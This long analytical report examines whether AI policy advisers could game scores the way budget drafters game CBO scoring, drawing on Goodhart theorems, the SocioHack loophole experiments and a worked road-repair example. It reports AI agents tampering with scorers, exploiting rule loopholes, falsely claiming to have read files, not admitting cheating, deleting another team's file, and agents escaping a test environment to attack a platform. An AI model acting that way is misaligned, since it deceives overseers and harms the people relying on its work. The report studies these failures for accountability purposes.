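- People care about several attributes of the world and want more of each.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.
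- The AI system gets a proxy that mentions only some of the attributes.
- The system keeps raising the proxy until it reaches the highest possible value, or gets as close as anyone likes.

The paper's first theorem is that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the process would not have settled. This holds however much people value the missing attribute.

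Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. By their second theorem, optimising the proxy will drive welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough.

Suppose welfare in the worked example is instead the sum of the logarithms of *s* and *u*, which suits goods that nobody can do without, such as food and water. An even split gives welfare of 7.8, while 99 units on the scored good and 1 on the other gives 4.6. Moving from there to 99.99 and 0.01 raises the score by about 0.01 and cuts welfare to zero, and welfare keeps falling without limit as *u* approaches zero.

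### When a partial score does little harm

These results depend on assumptions that often fail in practice. The most important is that scored and unscored goods compete. Suppose that in the square-root example every unit spent on *s* also produced half a unit of *u*. Spending everything on *s* would then give the highest possible welfare, 17.1, so a government that cared only about its score would also maximise welfare. If each unit spent on *s* produced only a tenth of a unit of *u*, the loss from spending everything on *s* would be about 9 percent, compared with 29 percent when it produced none. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken their result, but they expect some distortion as long as the links are imperfect.

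Diversion is also harmless if the goods are perfect substitutes. If welfare were *s* plus *u*, it would be 100 under any split. When they aren't perfect substitutes, a minimum allocation to the unscored good limits the damage. Requiring at least 25 units to go to *u* would keep welfare at 13.7 or above.

Mild optimisation does much less harm than full optimisation. In the square-root example, moving from an even split to 75 units on *s* raises the score by 1.6 and lowers welfare by only 0.5. The final unit, from 99 to 100, raises the score by 0.05 and lowers welfare by almost a full point. If the government starts with too little of the scored good, say 20 units, pursuing the score raises welfare until the split is even. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a simulated content feed. Its designers cared about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and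 the well-being of the community, but the system optimised only two of the four. Whichever two it optimised, overall value rose, levelled off and then fell below where it had started.

That pattern suggests stopping the optimisation or changing the proxy in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can keep gaining if they regularly rewrite the proxy around the attributes that currently matter most, and if the system changes the world slowly relative to how often they step in. The proof also requires the system to be efficient, meaning that it never sacrifices an unscored good for nothing. Without that condition, even a little optimisation can do harm, since a system might destroy a great deal of *u* for a tiny gain in *s*. They also show that a system which leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged will only do good, but they admit that this is hard to arrange when there are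 many such attributes and nobody has written them down.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar turn in AI training, where a high proxy score goes with real quality early on but the link later breaks down. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the harmful form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation, because errors can grow along any of the many dimensions a proxy omits. That claim depends on how hard a system optimises the proxy and on whether the omitted goods really compete with the scored ones, and a theorem can't settle either question. The paper also argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. This is convincing for anyone who sees only the score, but a city could find the turning point roughly by checking, for a sample of its housing plans, who still has a home in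 year three.

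## Do AI systems exploit written rules and scores?

In *Hacking the Tax Code* (Schneier on Security, 2020), the security researcher Bruce Schneier asked what would happen if someone gave a machine-learning system the entire US tax code and told it to find every way to owe less. He argued that tax law resembles software, with loopholes in place of bugs. "Any good ML system will naturally find and exploit hacks," he wrote, because only the rules constrain it. A year later, in the Belfer Center's *Exploring a World of AI Hackers*, he extended the prediction to financial regulation and the legislative process. At the time he called the idea science fiction, though "not stupid science fiction".

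In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained AI models to score well under simulated rules and checked whether the models found loopholes that regulators had already closed. This is the nearest experimental parallel to a drafter writing a bill to get a good budget score.

### Seventy-two simulated rule systems

The researchers built 72 rule systems, which they call SocioHack. For 32 of them, they took real regulations with well-documented loopholes and deleted the later amendments that had closed them. The deleted amendments became the answer key. The subjects include insider trading, bankruptcy, drug patents, airline tickets and the salary cap in professional basketball.

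Another 20 systems are synthetic. A language model wrote them around planted loopholes, and people checked and edited them. The last 20 retell the synthetic systems in invented worlds, such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance, so that a model can't rely on what it has read about real institutions.

The main model under test was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download. Each round of training had four steps:

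1. The model read the rules, its own role, and a list of what earned and lost points. It then wrote six plans in ordinary prose.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, worked out which actions each plan involved, applied a hidden description of their consequences and added up the points.
3. The training process rewarded the better plans. A plan that broke one of the patches added so far earned nothing. Any other valid plan earned 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score to date, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the six.
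4. Gemini turned each successful exploit into a patch, a new rule that was supposed to close the loophole, and the model saw that rule in the next round.

In the airline system, for example, a traveller earned a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for reaching the destination, and the airline could punish anyone it caught breaking its conditions. The model had 60 attempts at each system, in ten rounds of six plans, and never saw the answer key.

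### What the models found

The trained model found 61 percent of the historical loopholes, averaged over the 32 systems. Of the plans that the process kept as successful exploits, 91 percent matched a loophole that regulators had really closed. No prompt had told the model to look for loopholes, only to score well. (The second figure doesn't mean that nine plans in ten were exploits. People read a sample of 64 plans, and 18 of them described legitimate conduct that triggered none of the actions on the simulator's list.)

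The researchers compared training with three ways of using the same 60 attempts without changing the model:

| Percent of known loopholes found | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repeated sampling, no feedback | 54 | 44 | **61** |
| Repeated requests that include the patches | 43 | 46 | 51 |
| Combining and altering the best earlier plans | 53 | **52** | 59 |
| Training on the scores | **61** | **52** | 52 |

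Training gained only seven or eight points over plain sampling on the historical systems, and it did worse than plain sampling on the fictional ones. Most of the tendency to exploit rules was therefore in the model before anyone rewarded it. Even if a housing department never trained its adviser on grades, asking it for many drafts that score well could still produce plans that exploit the grading rules.

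Training may do more to raise the scores that exploits earn than to increase the number of exploits the model finds. In a system about social media engagement, the trained model's best score was about 25 times the best score from repeated requests, though that is one example out of 72. The skill also carried over to other rules. A model trained only on the historical systems beat models trained directly on the synthetic and fictional ones by more than 15 points. Liu and colleagues report the best of several saved versions here, so the true advantage is probably smaller because of the optimizer's curse.

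Four other downloadable models, trained in the same way, found between 46 and 52 percent of the historical loopholes.

About 13 percent of the distinct exploits on the historical systems matched nothing in the answer key. Liu and colleagues count these as new discoveries, but an unmatched plan counts as a miss in the 91 percent figure. Only an AI judge rated the feasibility of these unmatched exploits. Some may be loopholes that no regulator has noticed, and others may not work.

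### What happened as the patches accumulated

To see whether patching would eventually stop the exploits, the researchers extended the training on five historical systems from 10 rounds to 100.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches in force at the end | Round with the best score (first round = 0) | Answer key matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
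| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

In the airline and credit card systems, the most profitable plan came in the first or second round. Scores mostly fell after the peak, so the patches reduced what the exploits earned. But new loopholes kept appearing until the end, and many later plans reused an old mechanism, described in language that sounded more compliant. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the patches, many of which banned a visible way of earning points but not the mechanism behind it. The PAYGO law's partial rule against timing shifts has a similar gap.

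The researchers conclude that exploiting and patching keep pace with each other and never stabilize. Five systems are too few to establish that, and the falling scores suggest diminishing returns. In the last round, one of the six plans in the airline system (17 percent) passed the simulator's checks, and none passed in the other four systems. Six plans per round are also too few to establish that the patches worked.

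Real legislatures also fix flawed rules far more slowly than a simulator does. Schneier's example was a drafting mistake in the 2017 tax law that gave bereaved military families unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone agreed it was a mistake, but Congress had still not corrected it when he wrote. A forum post from July 2026, *can we rely on law*, treats this difference in speed as the main danger that SocioHack reveals, although its author thinks legal institutions can keep up if they prepare.

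When the researchers multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes by as much as 20, the first successful exploit came later, but the model still found most of the historical loopholes. Several changes to the training method, tried on three systems, lowered the share of loopholes found from 70 percent to 57 percent at best.

### Did the models recognise their own exploits?

When the researchers asked the trained model to criticise its own plans, it flagged only 37 percent of the exploits on average. It reliably flagged exploits that raised an obvious legal or ethical problem, but often missed those that relied on an ambiguous procedure or on how two institutions' rules interact. Budget gimmicks tend to resemble the exploits it missed. For example, moving a pension premium's due date from October to September breaks no law and sounds like a routine administrative change.

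Whether the models refused also depended heavily on the wording of the request. They often refused when the researchers bluntly asked for a way to hack the rules, but almost never when asked for a plan that would score well, even though many of the resulting plans exploited loopholes. An official who wants a gimmick is unlikely to ask for one by name, so a safeguard that reacts to wording would rarely stop the request.

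### Does any of the systems resemble budget scoring?

None of the systems that Liu and colleagues name concerns budget scores. The nearest historical ones deal with federal procurement and international tax avoidance.

The synthetic systems come a little closer to budget gaming, because the researchers built them from a list of ten kinds of loophole. One kind, the "temporal exploit", covers people who benefit now and push the burden into the future, such as a government that puts off reform by running deficits. Another covers behaviour that bunches just inside a threshold, much as the 2001 tax law came in just under its ten-year limit. But the published recall figures pool all ten kinds, so they can't show how well the models did on temporal exploits.

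The model's role is a better match because in each system it plays someone who wants the best result the rules allow, like congressional drafters who revise a bill to improve its score.

### Weak points of the study

Gemini 3 Flash simulated the consequences, judged whether plans matched the answer key and wrote the patches, so its errors could have affected every stage. Liu and colleagues had people check its matching and its reading of the plans. Gemini agreed with the final human verdict on 93 of 100 matching pairs, while the two human checkers agreed with each other on only 83. The checkers accepted 90 percent of its plan readings overall, but both accepted only 74 percent of those in which Gemini had recorded at least one action. Neither check covers the simulated consequences, and nobody knows whether a real airline or regulator would have responded as the simulator did.

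The trained model might also have learned to exploit the simulator's quirks instead of finding real loopholes. To test this, the researchers showed the model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 54 percent of the time and mostly favoured whichever plan came first. The researchers take this as evidence that it wasn't exploiting the simulator, but the evidence is weak, because training can push a model toward plans that score well without teaching it to predict the scores. The matches with real amendments are more convincing, since there is no particular reason that a plan that merely suited Gemini's quirks would match a reform that regulators once adopted.

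The phrase "no instruction to seek loopholes" is accurate but understates how much the training encouraged the model to find them. The training gave a bonus for beating the previous best score and closed each exploit once the model had used it, so the surest way to keep earning the bonus was to find another. The growing list of patches also showed the model what sort of plan had worked before. A city would be unlikely to train its housing adviser this way. Still, plain sampling, which used neither the bonus nor the patches, found 54 percent of the historical loopholes, so this objection applies only to the extra loopholes that training found.

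Memory could explain more of the result, because news reports and forums had discussed the historical loopholes for years and the models had probably read some of that material. A single airline plan matched nine of the ten amendments in its answer key and used the popular name for one ticketing trick. In the drug patent system, the model's discoveries followed the order of real reforms in 2003 and 2013 and then matched proposals that Congress had still not passed in 2026. A model that had read about the debate could have produced the same sequence, though Liu and colleagues present it as a search going beyond existing law.

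The fictional systems are the best test of whether the loopholes were simply remembered, because they contain no real institutions. Plain sampling found 61 percent of their loopholes and training found 52 percent, so memory can't be the whole explanation. But these loopholes may have been easier to guess, because another language model had planted them from a list of familiar types.

Whether a model recalls a loophole or works it out matters for judging its ability, but much less for judging its advice, because a model that has read about pension smoothing can propose it as easily as one that reinvents it.

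Finally, Liu and colleagues did not test any closed frontier models. A stronger model might find more loopholes, but its developers might also have trained it not to use them. Recent tests of such models show that training matters a great deal.

### Cheating in current models

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent is a model that carries out a task on a computer largely by itself. The tests cover 20 models and 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent cheats when it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. One agent, asked to free up shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was using.

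| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | **0.8%** |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | **62.8%** |

The rates in this table vary too much for any single rate to describe "AI". The rates for two Google models differ almost eightfold. Small differences between models mean less, because the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

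A low rate in 25 scenarios also doesn't rule out misbehavior in other settings. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation on a cybersecurity test exchanged messages about how to deceive its automatic scorer. They escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The US standards institute, NIST, counts a model's solution as cheating on an evaluation if the evaluator didn't intend it, because the test then no longer measures what it was meant to. This applies whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. Ed Lorenzen's definition of a budget gimmick, by contrast, depends partly on why a provision is in a bill. Motives are at least as hard to establish for an AI model as for a senator, so a definition that doesn't depend on them is easier to apply to AI.

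NIST gives examples of several ways scores become inflated. The research group METR saw models alter the tests or the scoring code. Scale AI, another evaluator, found models looking up answers online. When it blocked a site that hosted many of the tests, the models' performance fell by about 15 percent. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of common tests that no honest solution could pass, and some leading models cheated on most of them.

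Estimates of how often AI models cheat depend heavily on how carefully someone looks. NIST had found cheating in 0.3 percent of the records from one cybersecurity test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks and found far more. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent honestly, so the raw score overstated their ability by nearly 60 percent. Under the strictest instructions not to cheat, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more when warned.

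*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. According to CyberScoop, the models called their rule-breaking wrong less than half the time when a user challenged them. The institute found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and its researchers suspect training methods instead. The Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic study, which used different tasks, had found that more capable models generally cheated more. Gray Swan's results fit the institute's explanation better, since some of the newest models were at the low end.

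Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Of the agents that then saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too. Rejection was a poor deterrent, since 34 percent still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat. Congress likewise kept using pension smoothing after critics exposed it as a gimmick.

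### From computer tasks to policy advice

None of these tests graded advice to a real government. Most of the agents wrote code or attacked practice targets, and they often cheated by getting at an answer or a scoring program. An adviser drafting a housing plan may not have access to a scoring program. If it games its grade, it will more likely do so through the plan's content, as in SocioHack, where the plans followed the written rules but defeated their purpose. But no official in SocioHack read the plans or could reject one as absurd. A department therefore can't treat any of the rates above as the chance that its own adviser will game a grade.

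*Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to an adviser's daily work. The researchers asked 12 frontier agents to review collections of code or text, then compared each final report with a record of what the agent had opened. In two-thirds of the runs the agent skipped some of the files. In about four out of five of those incomplete runs it didn't tell the user, and often it claimed to have read everything. Runs with these false claims missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent opened every file, but a reader who saw only the reports couldn't have told the two kinds of run apart. Even if no agent was trying to raise a score, anyone who grades policy advice by how thorough it looks will reward the same behaviour.

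Test scenarios often contain a tempting shortcut, so rates in everyday use may be lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent. Nobody has measured the rate for policy work. At the same rate, an office that ran ten sessions a day would receive about one seriously misleading report a week.

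## How could an AI adviser, or the officials using it, game a score?

There is no well-documented case yet of an AI adviser gaming a score in real government work. That one could is an inference from how governments already use AI advice, from experimental systems that search for high-scoring policies, and from how people write bills with CBO's scoring in mind.

### What governments do with AI advice now

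In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026, The National reported in *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). In September 2026 the Cabinet launched an "AI Advisor" made up of 32 specialised assistants. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject and draw their recommendations from "an approved set of inputs and sources", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) reports that the system also links new topics to past Cabinet decisions and gives ministers a final recommendation on each topic.

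This is close to scored advice. Somebody chose four kinds of impact and a list of permitted sources, so ministers may never hear of a harm that fits none of the four or appears only in an unlisted source. But the announcement mentions no numerical grades, and an analyst could fit almost anything under "social".

It is also unclear how closely people will check the advice. The UAE Cabinet's secretary-general said at Davos in January 2026 that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). Yet the government plans to move half of its sectors and services to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*).

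In Britain, AI enters policy advice less formally, through civil servants who use it to draft. A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that over 221,000 of them had taken part in AI training that covered drafting advice and correspondence (reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (Koopman, 2026) reported that in October the AI minister ordered changes to guidance that had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI. A civil servant with a cost target can already ask a chatbot for a plan that fits it, even if the department has no grading program.

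### Systems that search for high-scoring policies

Researchers have built systems that look for policies with good scores. *TaxAgent* (2025) tested a language model as a tax planner and judged it on equality and productivity. *LLM Economist* (2025) simulates workers with invented biographies who decide how much to work. A language model judges how satisfied they are, and researchers can then search for the best tax policy in the simulation.

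The study most like scored AI advice is by Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*. They wanted to find promising ways to limit three harms that AI might do through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Their method has four steps:

1. Members of the public read short stories about a harm and propose actions against it. For political manipulation the list came to 31 actions, such as having schools teach digital literacy.
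2. The search picks a set of actions. A language model rewrites the stories as if those actions were in force, and OpenAI's o3-mini rates how severe and widespread the harm is before and after.
3. The set gains points for reducing harm and for public support, which comes from a survey, and loses points for cost, which the four researchers estimated themselves.
4. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, combines high-scoring sets, changes a few actions at random and scores the results. It stops when it no longer finds improvements.

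A search is necessary because 31 actions, each either in or out, make more than two billion possible sets. One run took a couple of days and cost between $60 and $180. The user decides how much each component counts:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{harm reduction} - \beta \times \text{cost} + \gamma \times \text{public support}$$

The recommendations changed a great deal with the weights. These are averages over the three harms, with severity rated from 1 to 5:

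| What the score counted | Actions recommended | Fall in rated severity |
|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 1 | 1.28 |
| Mostly harm, some cost and public support | 5 | 1.58 |
| Harm and cost equally | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm and public support equally | 7 | 1.73 |
| Harm only | **11** | **1.76** |

Going from three actions to eleven lowered the rated severity by only another 0.09 points, but the search still added the eight actions when severity was all that counted. The equal-weights result partly reflects the researchers' formula, which adds up the costs of all the actions but averages their public support. Every extra action therefore loses points, and an unpopular one loses more.

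The researchers had also marked some actions as nonviable, either because a democracy could not lawfully take them or because the technology did not exist. When the score did not include cost, 67 percent of the runs recommended at least one nonviable action. For sensationalism, four of the twelve actions in one set were nonviable, including a law against using AI to misrepresent the facts.

The study doesn't show that a cost score alone would have kept nonviable actions out, because whenever cost counted, a separate rule removed them before the search began. A score that left out viability did little to steer the search away from nonviable actions, but the search didn't seem to favour them either. For political manipulation, nine of the 31 actions were nonviable. A random choice of seven would include at least one of them 94 percent of the time, while the search did so in 75 percent of runs.

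Barnett and colleagues stress that the harm ratings measure *perceived* rather than actual harm reduction. The ratings from o3-mini agreed fairly well with people's, with a correlation of 0.79 for severity, but the people had also only read stories. An action that makes for a reassuring story would score well even if it didn't work. Because the search keeps the highest-scoring of hundreds of sets, its score is probably too high even if the ratings are right on average.

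No government has relied on these results. The researchers ran the method themselves, call it a proof of concept, and want people to review its recommendations.

### A road that is cheaper to patch on paper

Suppose a city has a damaged road. Repairing it properly costs 100 now. Patching it costs 20 now but lets the foundations decay, so the city will have to rebuild the road in year six for 150. The city scores plans by their total cost in years one to five, which leaves out the rebuild.

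| | Cost in year 1 | Cost in year 6 | Five-year score | Six-year score | Present value at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair now | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | **100** |
| Patch, then rebuild | 20 | 150 | **20** | 170 | **149** |

Patching scores 80 better than repairing. In present value, which counts the later bill at what it is worth today, patching costs about 49 more:

$$20 + \frac{150}{1.03^5} \approx 149$$

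Extending the score by one year would turn patching's advantage of 80 into a disadvantage of 70. Patching would really be cheaper only at interest rates above about 13 percent.

(The rebuilt road would be five years newer than the repaired one, which is worth something. If either road needed another repair costing 100 every twenty years, the delay would be worth about 17 today. Patching would still cost 32 more.)

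Suppose an AI adviser recommends the patch and doesn't mention the rebuild. This could have happened in at least three ways, and different people would be responsible in each.

### The adviser has learned what scores well

The system may tend to recommend patches because its developer trained it on scores. If the developer rewarded plans for low five-year costs, patching would have scored better than repairing whenever the later bill came after the fifth year. Even without such training, the city could end up with a similar system if it tested five AI systems on old cases and bought the one with the best scores, which would tend to be the one that recommended patches most often.

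In the SocioHack experiments, models trained on scores found more loopholes in some simulated rule systems. It is an inference that a model would learn to patch roads in the same way.

Something like the necessary set-up already exists for government work. For *POLIS-Bench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) produced 3,058 questions from 1,000 Chinese and English policy texts that ask a model to interpret a clause, propose a solution or judge whether something complies with the rules. They trained two open models on 2,500 of the questions and tested them on the rest. On several tasks the trained models matched or beat models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series.

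This training taught the models to imitate the reference answers and did not reward grades directly, so it isn't evidence of gaming. But the grading could penalize a useful warning, because an AI judge checks, among other things, whether an answer contains information that the reference answer lacks. If the reference never mentioned rebuilding the road in year six, an adviser that mentioned it could lose the mark. Yang and colleagues worry about "false success", meaning answers that look reasonable but depart from a policy's intent.

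Nobody here wants a ruined road. The city wants to save money, and the developer wants to please the city. The most obvious people to hold to account are those who chose a five-year score and whoever approved the adviser without checking what its plans would cost later. A developer that knew about the adviser's habit and sold the system anyway would share the blame. But all of them could truthfully say they never asked for a patch, so responsibility is harder to assign than when an official orders a particular result.

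### An official asks for a plan that reaches the score

The official may instead have started with a spending limit. Suppose the mayor has promised to spend no more than 30 on this road, and the official asks the adviser for a plan that costs less than that over five years. Only the patch qualifies, so even a system with no bad habits would recommend it.

Congressional drafters describe fitting a policy to a number they already have. Gilbert (2026), drawing on experience inside the UK government, writes in *How AI can transform policymaking* that a minister or political adviser sometimes already has a confident view about a policy. That view may be wrong, and the people present may lack the authority, or any reason, to say so. An AI adviser has no career to protect, so in principle it could correct the minister, but it is less likely to do so if the official asks only for a plan that fits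 the number. The models in SocioHack almost never refused a request for a plan that would score well.

An official can ask for a cheap plan without gaming the score. If a city has only 30 to spend, patching may be the best it can do. But an official who knows about the rebuild games the score by leaving it out and presenting the 80 as a saving.

Responsibility is clearest in this case, since the official made the request and knew what it was for. In Britain the minister would also have to answer for the patch, even without having seen what the official typed. *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (Romeo, 2026) explains that since a court case in 1943 the law has not distinguished between officials' decisions and ministers' decisions.

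### Officials choose the scorer after seeing the results

In the third case, the adviser may be honest and may propose honest plans. The official asks for a ten-year comparison, sees that patching costs 170 and the alternative costs 100, and asks for a five-year comparison instead. Or the official keeps the ten-year period but changes the question from how to maintain the road to how to reopen it by spring at the lowest cost. The adviser answers each question correctly, but the official passes on only the convenient answer.

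Senator Lindsey Graham's choice of a new baseline in 2025 is the nearest example in Congress. US agencies have done something similar with their own targets. A 1993 law requires them to set performance goals and report the results, and was meant to link those results to their budgets. According to *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026), agencies learned to set goals they could reliably meet.

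AI would make this cheaper. At the prices Barnett and colleagues paid, an official could run five sets of weights on one harm for at most $900 and show colleagues only one of the results. The wording of the question could matter as much as the weights. When the researchers put the actions against all three harms into a single search with equal weights, it recommended eight actions on average, only two of them from the unemployment list. An official who wanted to do little about unemployment could get a recommendation to match by asking about all three harms together.

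Barnett and colleagues argue that their method makes users state their priorities in advance instead of choosing from a set of results. This helps only if users commit to the weights before the first run.

Changing the scorer late can also be right. An official who notices the rebuild in year six and extends the score to ten years has improved it. The fair test is whether the official disclosed the change and applied the new scorer to every plan, not only the favourite. Even with this test, it may be hard to hold anyone to account, because choosing the scorer may be part of the official's job, as Graham said it was part of his.

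Schneier (2023), in *Will AI Hack Our Democracy?*, argues that what AI can do matters less than whom it works for. His argument fits the official who orders a result or changes the scorer, but it fits the learned habit less well, because a system that patches roads out of habit harms the city it works for.

### Budget devices in the form of advice

The main budget devices all have counterparts in scored advice. The matches in this table are inferences, and the examples are invented.

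| Device in budget scoring | Counterpart in AI advice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cost past the end of the window | A cost just past the scored horizon | Patching the road |
| Sunsets | A lasting commitment labelled as a pilot | A two-year "pilot" of rent subsidies that the city expects to renew |
| A convenient baseline | Favourable assumptions | A forecast that nearly every landlord will accept the subsidies |
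| Savings from offsets that nobody has named | Promises too vague to score | "Partnerships" that will keep tenants in their homes |
| Effects outside the federal budget | Harms in categories that nobody grades | Families housed far from their jobs and schools |

Delaying a cost is the closest match, because it works against any score that has a cutoff. The pilot label works only if the grader accepts it as true, the way scorekeepers must accept an expiry date in a tax law. It would work on a program that adds up the listed costs, but a person reading the plan might ask what happens in year three.

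Favourable assumptions may be easier to use in AI advice than in Congress. CBO makes its own forecasts, so a bill's sponsors can't just assume that it will succeed. But an AI adviser may write both the plan and the forecast that determines its grade. In Barnett and colleagues' study, language models wrote the account of what each policy would achieve and also rated that account.

Policymakers already make promises that are hard to check. Gilbert describes officials so anxious to avoid a measurable failure that they choose very long horizons or very diluted effects. By the time anyone can judge the policy, the money has been spent and those responsible have moved on. A grader that deducts points for visible weaknesses but ignores claims it can't test would reward an AI system for giving advice that is just as hard to check.

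Gilbert's main example is a British reform of probation, the supervision of offenders outside prison. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice handed low- and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies and paid them by results. But data on reoffending took two years to arrive, and nobody could tell which company had caused a change. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, while the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22 percent. If graded only on the share, the reform would have looked like a success. Ending the contracts early cost taxpayers £467 million.

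Wrong decisions on disability claims at the US Social Security Administration are a current example of a harm that a score could miss. Under its performance plan, the agency aims to cut the time for an initial decision to 215 days, and it relies on automation to reduce the backlog. Ho and colleagues point out that the plan includes little about how the agency will measure the accuracy of the automated steps. The agency tracks total overpayments and underpayments, but those figures don't show which errors the software caused. An AI adviser graded on processing time alone could propose changes that speed up decisions but leave more claimants with wrong ones.

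### What record would tell the causes apart?

Suppose an auditor opens the road file in year six, when the bill for the rebuild arrives. The file contains a recommendation to patch, with a five-year cost of 20. An official's order and a system's habit could have produced the same document word for word, so the auditor would need a record of how it came about:

- every request the official made, including those whose answers the official discarded;
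- every draft, since an early one may have mentioned the rebuild;
- the date on which someone set the five-year horizon, and any later changes to it;
- the version of the system, and the grades that its developer or the city used to train or choose it.

If an early draft included a warning about year six and the warning disappeared after the official asked for a shorter version without "speculative" costs, the official is responsible for the omission. If the official had only asked how to maintain the road and no draft ever contained the warning, the omission more likely came from the system.

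The auditor could then run an experiment. Repeating the request without the scoring criteria would miss a habit that came from training, so a better test compares the system with an earlier version, from before the training on grades. The auditor would give both versions the official's actual request and a neutral one that mentions no target or horizon, and would repeat each many times because the answers vary. With invented figures, the possible results look like this:

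| Share of answers that recommend patching | Earlier version, neutral request | Earlier version, official's request | Trained version, neutral request | Trained version, official's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request is the cause | 5% | **95%** | 5% | **95%** |
| The training is the cause | 5% | 5% | **95%** | **95%** |
| Either is enough | 5% | **95%** | **95%** | **95%** |
| It takes both | 5% | 5% | 5% | **95%** |

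The system's explanation of why it recommended the patch would be much weaker evidence, because the trained model in SocioHack failed to identify most of its own exploits.

If the earlier version also recommends patching after a neutral request, the habit may come from the developer's original training, and the auditor would need a different system for comparison. The experiment also can't show whether an official chose the horizon after seeing the results, which the auditor can learn only from the dates and the discarded answers.

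The city also needs permission to test the system. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that nearly licensed an AI product under terms that prohibited any "test or review". The school got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations. A city that accepted such a clause couldn't lawfully run the auditor's experiment.

Even a complete log leaves out whatever happened before someone opened the AI system. Gilbert recalls watching, more than once, as four men from the same school settled a policy overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, ready to announce in the morning. If they had then asked an AI adviser for a plan to match, the log would include their request but not who had decided what the plan should contain, or why.

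## Where does the comparison with budget scoring fail?

The road example makes AI advice look more like a budget than it usually is. All the road's costs are in money, and in year six a bill arrives that anyone can compare with the plan. Much policy advice can't be measured in a single unit and never leads to such a bill. AI advice also differs from budget scoring in who knows about the gaming, who can see it, how many drafts people can test, and whether the adviser has anything to gain. Most of these differences make the warning from Congress more serious, but one weakens it considerably.

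### No common unit and no final bill

A budget score is a single amount in dollars, and after each fiscal year CBO compares its projections with what the government collected and spent. CBO (2026) found that its June 2024 projections for fiscal 2025 were 6 percent too low for revenue and 2 percent too low for spending. The administration later raised tariffs, which explains part of the revenue error.

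This yearly check covers the whole budget and reveals little about individual laws. *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections* (Elmendorf 2013) explained that most laws change existing programs, and nobody can observe what those programs would have cost otherwise. Medicare's drug benefit is a rare exception because it was new, and it cost about 35 percent less than CBO had projected. The Affordable Care Act is more typical. Its score counted savings from provisions that the government often failed to carry out, and, as a critic at the Mercatus Center complained, CBO said it could not update the score for the law as a whole.

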